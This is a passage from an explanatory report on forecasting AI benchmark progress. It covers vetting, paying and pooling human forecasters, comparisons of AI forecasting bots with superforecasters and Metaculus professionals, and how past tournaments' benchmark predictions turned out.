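Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions closed within "a few weeks to several months", according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), while most clients want to know about benchmark scores a year or more ahead. Sempere's 2023 list of obstacles begins with the lack of feedback. Someone who forecasts three months ahead can check the result and adjust four times a year, which isn't possible with five-year forecasts. Short-range practice can also teach habits that fail over longer periods, such as predicting little change. Forecasters may not notice the problem, because they often can't say where their intuitions came from.

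There is some evidence that skill extends to slightly longer periods. According to Kokotajlo, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. A one-year benchmark forecast looks only about two months further ahead than that, though the superforecasters were predicting geopolitics.

Evidence on forecasts more than a few years ahead is thin and mixed. Sempere quotes Tetlock as writing in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by five years ahead. But Sempere also cites a 2023 study in which experts got a Brier score of 0.07 on slow-changing variables in world politics 25 years ahead. Lower Brier scores are better, but this one is hard to judge without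 knowing how often the events happened. If they happened 7.5% of the time, someone who forecast 7.5% for every event would also score 0.07.

Sempere also quotes Dan Luu's review of futurists' predictions. Luu found that the relatively accurate futurists knew their subject deeply and had a record of learning from their mistakes. The poor ones tended to apply one big idea to everything, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). This suggests that a client should give more weight to subject knowledge when the deadline is further away, although AI benchmarks may change as much in two years as political systems do in twenty.

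### Carlini's 90% ranges

Overconfidence is one weakness a client can easily detect. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) contains about 30 questions on what AI would be like in 2027 and 2030. Half ask for a probability, and the other half ask for a range that the reader is 90% sure will contain the answer. If readers are well calibrated, about nine in ten of their ranges will contain it.

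For one question, readers gave ranges for the share of human participants that the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Three months later, *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed that at most half the readers could be right, because their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no single value fell inside more than half of them. A reader who answered "0 to 100" would have been certain to be right.

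Carlini could show this overconfidence before any of the questions had an answer, because it depends only on how much the ranges overlap. A calibrated group can do badly on one question and make up for it on others, but he found the same overconfidence on all of them. The result shows that a stated confidence of 90% means little without a track record. It doesn't show that superforecasters make the same mistake about AI, because the readers were volunteers who hadn't been selected for skill.

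Ranges on AI questions are not always too narrow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts whose 90% ranges had so far missed only once, on when AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. According to the article, this record would be awe-inspiring if not for the results of a second survey.

A client can run a version of Carlini's test on a single candidate by asking for 90% ranges on twenty questions. A candidate whose ranges contain the answer 90% of the time has only about a 4% chance of missing five or more. One whose ranges contain it only half the time has a more than 99% chance of doing so. The questions shouldn't all depend on the same event. The client should also check how wide the ranges are, because a candidate could pass by giving eighteen absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones.

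### Vetting a candidate

- Ask for every forecast the candidate made on a platform or in a contest, with dates, including the bad ones. Ignore any prediction without a probability or a deadline.
- Find out which scoring rule and which scale the scores use.
- Compare the candidate with other people who answered the same questions at the same time. If only raw scores exist, work out what someone would have scored by giving the base rate every time.
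- Count how many separate developments the questions cover. With fewer than about 30, look only for serious errors. Even a couple of hundred won't reliably separate two candidates who differ by ten percentage points.
- If the candidate is known for winning a contest, ask how many people entered, and give most weight to forecasts made afterwards.
- Score the first forecast on each question separately if the job is a single forecast without updates.
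- Look separately at questions about AI and at questions that took a year or more to resolve. If there are only a few of either, treat a strong general record as encouraging but not decisive.
- Ask the candidate to explain one bad miss in writing. A good answer identifies which assumption failed and what the candidate now does differently.
- If the record is too thin, pay for a trial of twenty numerical questions on different AI topics that close within three months, with a 90% range for each. Use the trial to reject overconfident candidates, not to rank the rest.

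## Recruiting, paying and pooling forecasters, human or AI

A client who has a list of suitable forecasters then has to decide how many to hire, how to pay them and how to combine their answers. Since 2026, the client has also had to consider whether an AI system could do the job for a few dollars.

### Choosing the panel

A panel of both domain experts and generalists can use the experts' knowledge of recent results and the generalists' practice at expressing uncertainty. In the 2022 tournament by Karger and colleagues, the superforecasters' first forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% around the time those forecasts were due. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard the news in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts after the two groups exchanged arguments. But the experts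 gave narrower ranges, and Steinhardt suspects that they were overconfident about extreme outcomes.

After the first year of the Berkeley contest, Steinhardt had the impression from hallway conversations that experts underestimated progress even more than the paid forecasters did. Experts who wrote down probabilities in the tournament, with a small amount of money at stake, did better. He attributes the difference partly to effort and partly to selection, since the experts who bother to register forecasts may be the better ones.

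The client can put the question to an open crowd, a paid team or a market. An open crowd is cheap, but usually far fewer people forecast regularly than enter. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone, had 1,130 human entrants in spring 2026. Only 54 of them forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*.

A paid team costs more, but the client can choose the questions and require written reasons. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, recruits some of them from its public website. Hatch writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that people must answer at least 100 questions there before the company will consider them.

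In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. This works only if enough people care about the question, and few want to bet on an obscure benchmark. Distant deadlines also distort prices. A share that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth only about 95 cents to someone who could earn 5% elsewhere, so its price may stay below $1.

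A study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms found that events happened at roughly the rates the platforms' probabilities implied. But in some highly consequential areas the platforms consistently overestimated or underestimated the outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). A platform that is well calibrated overall may therefore still be poorly calibrated on AI.

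Old forecasts can make a pooled forecast less accurate, whatever the format. When Hypermind's forecasts for 2023 did poorly, one reader wondered whether some of them hadn't been updated since the previous year. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight in the pooled forecast on its site. A client with a small panel can ask everyone to update on fixed dates and whenever the record changes. If the client needs only one forecast for one decision, it's simpler to collect all the answers in the same week.

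### Paying for accuracy

The Berkeley contest offered $5,000 in prizes for each question, which is $1,250 for each of its four deadlines. A client with the same budget could pay by a proper scoring rule. For a yes-or-no question with 50 participants, the payment to each could be

payment = $25 × (1 − Brier score)

A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects to earn $19.75. Saying 80% instead lowers the expected payment to $19.50, so honesty earns only 25 cents more. The rule also pays little for research. An afternoon of reading that moves a forecaster from 50% to the true chance of 80% raises the expected payment by $2.25.

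A single large prize for the best forecast rewards exaggeration, even though it looks like a stronger incentive. Imagine 100 people competing for $1,250 who all believe that an event has an 80% chance. If everyone says 80%, they each get $12.50. If one of them says 100% instead, that person has an 80% chance of winning the whole prize, worth $1,000 on average. The client then receives forecasts that the forecasters themselves don't believe. Ranking people over many questions makes exaggerating less profitable, but someone who is behind near the end still has a reason to gamble.

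According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the Metaculus Cup divides its $5,000 prize in proportion to participants' points. This leaves less to gain from finishing just ahead of everyone else. Another option is to pay fewer people. With five forecasters and up to $250 each, the same exaggeration from 70% to 80% costs $2.50, and the research earns $22.50, which is still poor pay for an afternoon. It makes more sense to pay a fixed fee for the work, including a written rationale, and add a bonus based on the score. The Good Judgment Project paid a flat fee with no bonus, and its best forecasters still worked hard enough to stay ahead.

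A bonus also motivates forecasters less if they have to wait for it. People who forecast the June 2025 records in August 2021 waited almost four years for the answers. Adding a few questions that close within months lets the client pay part of the bonus early.

### The entry form

A scoring rule can reward honest forecasts only if people can enter them. One participant recalled that Hypermind's limit on the width of distributions "massively constrained some predictions".

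Limiting the spread that forecasters can enter can make unlikely outcomes look much less likely. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for next year's record is a bell curve centred on 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This gives a 9% chance of a record above 50%. If the form allows a standard deviation of at most 8 points, that chance falls to 0.6%. The forecast still has the right centre, but the client would conclude that a jump to 50% was almost impossible.

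A form that accepts only bell curves has a similar problem. Forecasters can't use it to record a belief that the score will either stay where it is or rise a long way, which is a reasonable belief about a new benchmark. Asking for five percentiles, such as the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th, avoids most of this problem. The form should then show forecasters what their answers imply ("You give a 9% chance to a record above 50%") and let them correct it. Before opening the question, the organiser should test the form by entering some very wide and lopsided forecasts.

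### Inside information

Readers disagreed about whether the forecaster who already knew GPT-4's score on MMLU was right to skip that question. One argued that prediction markets should encourage insiders because their knowledge makes the forecast more accurate. Another replied that people who learn something in confidence owe their source a duty not to trade on it. The first reader is right about accuracy, but if a forecaster had signed a confidentiality agreement, the client would be paying them a prize of a few hundred dollars for breaking it.

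The client might not even get much accuracy in return. Suppose ten members of a panel forecast 78% for MMLU and an insider forecasts 86%, almost exactly the eventual record. The median is still 78%, and the mean rises only to 78.7%, so the insider would probably collect the largest bonus while barely changing the panel's forecast. In a market, an insider with enough money could keep buying until the price reflected the inside information, and ordinary traders would lose money to the insider.

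A client can ask panel members to declare any unpublished results they know and to skip the questions these affect. The organiser should keep these withdrawals private, because if an AI company's employee suddenly drops out of one question, the other forecasters can infer that the employee knows of a relevant unpublished result.

### Why pooling works

Combining several forecasts into one is called aggregation, or pooling. The benefit of taking the mean follows from an identity:

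(m − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

Here T is the true value, xᵢ is each person's forecast and m is the mean forecast. The left side is the crowd's squared error. The right side is the average squared error of its members, minus the variance of their forecasts. The equation follows from writing each person's error as (xᵢ − m) + (m − T), squaring it and averaging over everyone. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean sum to zero.

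Suppose three people forecast 50, 60 and 80, and the true value is 70. They miss by 20, 10 and 10 points, so their squared errors are 400, 100 and 100, which average 200. The mean forecast is 63.3, and the variance of the forecasts around it is 155.6. The squared error of the mean forecast is therefore 200 − 155.6 = 44.4, so it misses by 6.7 points, less than any of the three people.

| Forecasts | True value | Average squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error |
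|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 80 | 70 | 200 | 155.6 | 44.4 |
| 50, 60, 80 | 90 | 866.7 | 155.6 | 711.1 |
| 10, 50, 60, 80 | 70 | 1,050 | 650 | 400 |

The mean forecast's squared error can never be larger than the members' average squared error, but it can be larger than the best member's. In the middle row, one person is only 10 points off and the crowd is almost 27 points off. Everyone in that row forecast too low, so their errors could not cancel, and pooling removed less than a fifth of the average squared error. In the last row, a forecast of 10 increased the spread to more than four times its earlier value but still made the crowd worse, because disagreement helps only when it comes from people who are reasonably accurate.

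### Median, mean and more extreme forecasts

The median is less sensitive to bad forecasts. In the example, adding a forecast of 10 lowers the mean from 63.3 to 50 but the median only from 60 to 55. Without that forecast, the mean is closer than the median to the true value of 70. The median is the safer choice for an open crowd, where some entries will be careless or mistyped. In a small team of vetted people, an unusual forecast may come from the one member who knows something the others don't, so the client should ask for the reason before choosing a formula that discounts it.

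Pooling full distributions takes more care. Suppose one forecaster is sure the record will be between 50% and 60%, and another is sure it will be between 70% and 80%, with every value in each range equally likely. Averaging their percentiles gives a pooled forecast of 60% to 70%, a range that both forecasters ruled out. Averaging their probabilities instead puts half the weight on each original range, which keeps the disagreement visible. Metaculus averages probabilities for numerical forecasts and uses the median for yes-or-no questions.

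For yes-or-no questions, some organisers also push the pooled probability towards 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. A common formula is

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

with a greater than 1. If a is 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

The case for doing this depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so all three together give odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is 93%. The average of their forecasts is only 70% because nobody has seen all the evidence. If all three had instead read the same announcement, 70% would already be the right answer.

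People who forecast AI benchmarks mostly follow the same announcements and papers, so their information probably overlaps a lot, which weakens the case for extremizing. Extremizing also worsens the score when the forecast is wrong. If the event doesn't happen, moving from 70% to 84% increases the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.71. A client should try extremizing only after choosing the parameter a on past questions and testing it on different ones.

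### How many forecasters

Shared information also limits the value of a larger panel. If each person's typical error is s and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, the typical error of the mean of n forecasts is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If one person's typical error (s) is 10 points and the correlation between people's errors (r) is 0.3, the mean of five people's forecasts is typically off by 6.6 points, the mean of ten by 6.1, and the mean of a hundred still by 5.5. If the errors were independent, the mean of ten would typically be off by 3.2. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and the actual correlation is likely to be higher after a surprise that everyone missed, such as Minerva's score on MATH.

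Adding weaker forecasters can make the pool worse. The clearest recent evidence comes from Metaculus' tournaments for forecasting bots, which are programs built on AI models. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points below a team of professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored 4.51 points below the professionals, teams of two to ten bots scored about two points below, and larger teams did worse. Bots' errors may be more or less alike than people's, but these results support hiring five to ten good forecasters and spending any remaining money on more of their time.

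Members of a small panel can also share facts and catch each other's oversights, such as the superforecasters' low first forecasts on MATH. But a confident speaker can lead everyone towards the same mistake. The organiser can reduce this risk by collecting private forecasts first, then having members exchange reasons and revise their forecasts in private.

### AI systems against superforecasters

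A panel made up entirely of AI systems may be the cheapest option. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Its "dataset" questions come from templates filled with economic, financial and other regularly updated data, and its "market" questions come from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026.

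The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is small enough to reject equal accuracy, but moderate differences in either direction would also fit the data.

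The Forecasting Research Institute had predicted this by extending a trend. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and that the best models had improved by 0.015 in the previous year. The institute projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. It also projected parity for June on dataset questions and August on market questions. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions.

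Good Judgment disputes the comparison. It has a commercial interest, because it sells human forecasts and owns the trademark "Superforecaster", though it is also building AI forecasting tools. Its main objection, which is easy to verify, is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and today's AI systems answer entirely different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but warns that this comparison gets less reliable over time.

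Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Their results would therefore understate what a paid team can do. But a reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark favours people, because it compares a single model with the median of a whole crowd. This is a good point about single models, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which pools several.

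Good Judgment also considers the questions too narrow. Some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could be settled from a database, unlike much of what its clients ask. This objection matters less for forecasting benchmarks, because a benchmark score is also a number anyone can look up.

Copying market prices matters more. ForecastBench gives AI systems the current price for market questions, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. A client asking about a new benchmark will often have no market price to give the system, so the system's score on market questions may overstate how well it would do.

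### AI systems against Metaculus professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving ten professional forecasters and the bots the same questions in the same season, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picks the ten best bots on separate questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

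using the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means when the bots gave the right answer a 70% probability, the professionals typically gave it about 85%. At −0.26, the professionals would have given it 70.2%. The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 93.5% of the time. The data are consistent with a small lead for either side. In spring, when the teams had 99 questions in common, the 95% range for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

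The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Pooling seems to have helped the bots more, since the pooled teams of bots and professionals were nearly level with each other in both seasons.

Hatch objects that Metaculus' professionals are not Good Judgment superforecasters. This objection has not been refuted, because nobody has given both groups and the leading AI systems the same questions under the same conditions. *Not So Fast* also cites Metaculus' report that its professionals led in every contest "by a large margin", but that does not describe the 2026 results.

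In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. These results are weaker evidence because the human entrants may not be the best available. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares results like these to exhibition matches.

### Cost and speed

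A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch offers an AI forecast for a few dollars in ten minutes. The forecaster at Telling the Future estimates that an AI system can do a week of his research and analysis in half an hour.

At $5 a forecast, a client could update a question every week for a year for $260. The client could also ask about both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses and several deadlines, instead of choosing one version of the question to save money. Ten runs of one system are less independent than forecasts from ten people, because the runs share the same training and usually the same sources. Averaging them removes some random variation but leaves the mistakes they have in common. Using systems from different developers should help more. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots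 combine several forecasts and then adjust the result for calibration.

AI systems also have an advantage in common with trend lines: their owners can test them on past events. A company can give its system only information available before a certain date, ask it about later events, change the instructions and try again. The model must have finished training before that date, or its training data may contain the answer. This makes it hard to test the newest models on questions about events a year ahead.

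### Forecasting AI progress itself

None of these comparisons gives a separate result for AI progress. ForecastBench draws its dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. Metaculus includes questions about AI in its tournaments but breaks down the spring results only by answer type. The bots did somewhat better than the professionals on 21 numerical questions that spring, which is encouraging for using bots to forecast benchmark scores, but Metaculus warns against relying on such a small sample. There appears to be no published contest between AI systems and people in forecasting next year's benchmark records.

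Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. It cites the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Some of the experts it consulted see no special problem, because advances in AI tend to come together. Several years of low forecasts may therefore amount to one large miss, and later forecasts could turn out too high. Others think the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly works worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models.

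If the second group is right, adding an AI system to a human panel won't correct the panel's low forecasts, because the system's forecasts have the same error. Changing the instructions won't easily fix this either. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when a user asks an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress, it raises all its forecasts about AI without working out what the assumption implies for each question. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for percentiles. Including some on benchmark records would provide the missing comparison.

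## How forecasters' benchmark predictions turned out

Enough deadlines have passed to check the AI benchmark scores that people predicted in five large forecasting exercises. In most of them, forecasters expected too little progress. The errors ranged from less than one point to almost 38, depending on the benchmark and on who made the forecast.

### The Hypermind contest of 2021

Forecasters in the Berkeley contest could enter predictions on Hypermind from August to the end of September 2021. The first date they made predictions for was 30 June 2022.

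| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising small images that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The forecasters expected the MATH record to rise by about 6 points, and it rose by 43. Their first forecast above 50% was for June 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt. They expected the MMLU record to rise by 8 points, and it rose by almost 19. Both results were far into the upper tails of the pooled distributions. The results on the two vision benchmarks were also some way from the centre of the distributions, but forecasters had given such values a real chance.

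The forecasters were far off on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and language models set the records on both. Someone who underestimated language models in 2021 would have been wrong about both benchmarks but could still have been roughly right about the image and video benchmarks.

In his talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt discussed whether the MATH result reflected surprising progress or poor forecasting. The contest had put more of its prize money on the later deadlines, so less than a quarter of each question's $5,000 depended on the 2022 forecast. Hypermind's form also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter.

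Lifland's own published forecasts suggest that these problems don't explain the miss on MATH. He gave the MATH result even less probability than the Hypermind crowd did, although the form would have let him enter a wider distribution. He later estimated a 90% chance that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile if the form had accepted any distribution. For MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that a better form would have brought the result inside his 90% range, so the form may explain some of that error.

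The other forecast came from Samotsvety, a group Steinhardt chose for its good record and particular interest in AI. He paid it about $2,500, at a high hourly rate, to predict the MATH record in 2026. Its members, using software that accepted any distribution, gave only about a 25% chance that the record would exceed 50.3% in 2026. Minerva reached that level in June 2022, and by January 2025 the record was 94.8%. The forecast was much too low, even though the choice of group was consistent with most of the advice on choosing forecasters.

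Steinhardt had the impression that machine-learning researchers would have done worse, but his evidence was indirect because few of them had written down predictions. He had thought the contest's MATH forecasts were aggressive, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than the median researcher. Sarma and colleagues report that by the second year, researchers' calibration had improved while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

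### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and colleagues ran a tournament from June to October 2022 that directly compared superforecasters with experts. It covered nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

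By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and four of these concerned tests of AI ability. One was about QuALITY, a benchmark of questions on long passages of text, and another asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

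| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, but the experts were less so on every question. If the four results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would show that the experts had given the whole set about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. But better reasoning by language models probably contributed to all four results. If they count as one development, the experts' advantage is only a factor of two to four.

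The participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, four months after Minerva raised the MATH record to 50.3%. Not yet knowing about that result may explain some of the low first forecasts, but it is therefore a weak explanation for errors in the final ones.

Across all the questions with answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters did much worse than experts on AI, and their better climate forecasts help to explain why the two groups were about equal overall. For 2024, superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram, and experts predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide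 from the air that year, experts expected 0.60 million, and the result was 0.01 million.

The experts expected faster technical progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. These results don't show whether AI experts understood their subject better or whether experts in general are optimistic about their own field and that optimism happened to be right for AI.

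The tournament's AI results may also reflect the views of fairly few people. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* analyses the tournament's questions about computing power and spending, and it combines forecasts from several kinds of expert because so few AI specialists answered. If a similar number answered the benchmark questions, a few unusually optimistic specialists could have shifted the experts' figures.

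Taking the median of each group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over all 38 questions. This could help much less on the AI questions, because most people had made the same error.

### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Open Philanthropy's reviewer, Javier Prieto, looked at the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

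Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* tests for bias by checking where each result fell in its forecast distribution. If forecasters predict progress that is neither too fast nor too slow, about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of the distribution. The results for all 69 questions together were consistent with this pattern, so there was no evidence of bias.

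Sorting the questions by subject revealed errors in opposite directions that had cancelled out in the total. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though this could have been chance. A client who checked only a panel's overall bias on AI questions would have missed its underestimation of benchmark progress.

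Prieto doubts that some of the other questions measured AI progress at all. Several concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing.

Prieto judged that none of the biggest benchmark misses were due to the unlucky timing of a paper appearing just before the deadline, as Minerva's did. Accuracy was no lower on questions due in about two years than on those due within a year. The pooled forecasts did better than an even spread over the allowed range about 70% of the time. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and an even spread scores zero.

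Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Metaculus ran an earlier series in late 2019 and early 2020 with a mixture of its top forecasters and AI safety experts, and Prieto found no bias in their forecasts on the 34 questions that had been settled. In July 2021, an analysis of 64 AI questions found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Both sets of questions were too small or too mixed to show much about benchmarks alone, but they are a reason not to assume that forecasters will always underestimate progress.

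### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best results came from the AI Digest survey, whose 421 respondents predicted what the record scores would be at the end of 2025. The starting scores below are the ones the organisers showed after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a system starts with, and 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
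|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |

The final column shows good calibration. On average, 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result, although the OSWorld figure may still use the earlier result of 66.3%. Fewer than half the respondents gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. There were also only five benchmarks, so a ten-point change in one result could have changed the average considerably.

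The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it combined low forecasts made before o3's announcement with high ones made after it. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the median of the earlier forecasts a year before the deadline.

The RE-Bench forecast was also close, but the result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, in which case the forecast would have been too low. Respondents who predicted at least 1.2 tended to argue that companies would work hard on this kind of task and that its fast feedback suited reasoning models. Those who predicted less than 0.9 mostly gave no real reasons.

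Optimists about OSWorld saw its tasks as engineering problems that companies could solve with more time. Pessimists thought the tasks depended on interpreting images of the screen, which language models did badly. Epoch AI considers the pessimists' argument overstated because a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, though few forecasters probably knew that when they answered.

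The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, partly because respondents expected companies to hide high scores. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents' forecasts were too high. They expected companies to concentrate on the benchmark and reasoning models to be especially good at coding. They also thought that the score, then about 72%, was on the steep part of an S-curve and would soon reach around 90%.

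The median forecast of 88% allowed little for problems that no model could solve. Epoch AI later found that all the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems at least once, so a single system would have had to do slightly better than all of them combined to reach the median. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had kept the record near 80%, because earlier estimates put the error rate between 5% and 10%, but OpenAI's later audit found many more faults.

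The survey's respondents weren't typical of AI researchers or of the public. AI Digest found most of them through the social network X and its own newsletter. 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

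Respondents in this group who expected such machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Respondents did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 57.7% of respondents' 80% ranges contained it. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. In the Metaculus tournament, people had underestimated benchmark results and slightly overestimated economic indicators. Now that respondents have forecast benchmarks well and revenue poorly for a year, it is harder to believe that people understand AI's economic effects and misjudge only its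 test scores.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The institute chose people policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel, known as LEAP, is a better guide to mainstream expert opinion than the AI Digest survey.

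In forecasts the institute published in November 2025, the median expert expected the FrontierMath record to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90%, the level that Murphy and colleagues call saturation. By September 2026, the record was 94%, according to Todd, so the systems passed the median expert's forecast more than four years early. Some of the rise probably came from Epoch AI's correction of the problems in June 2026, which the experts could not have known about in 2025. But the corrections would have to account for more than 19 percentage points to bring the record below the median expert's forecast for 2030.

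The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, went out of date almost immediately. In a survey open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a record of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher record of 53% by the end of 2025.

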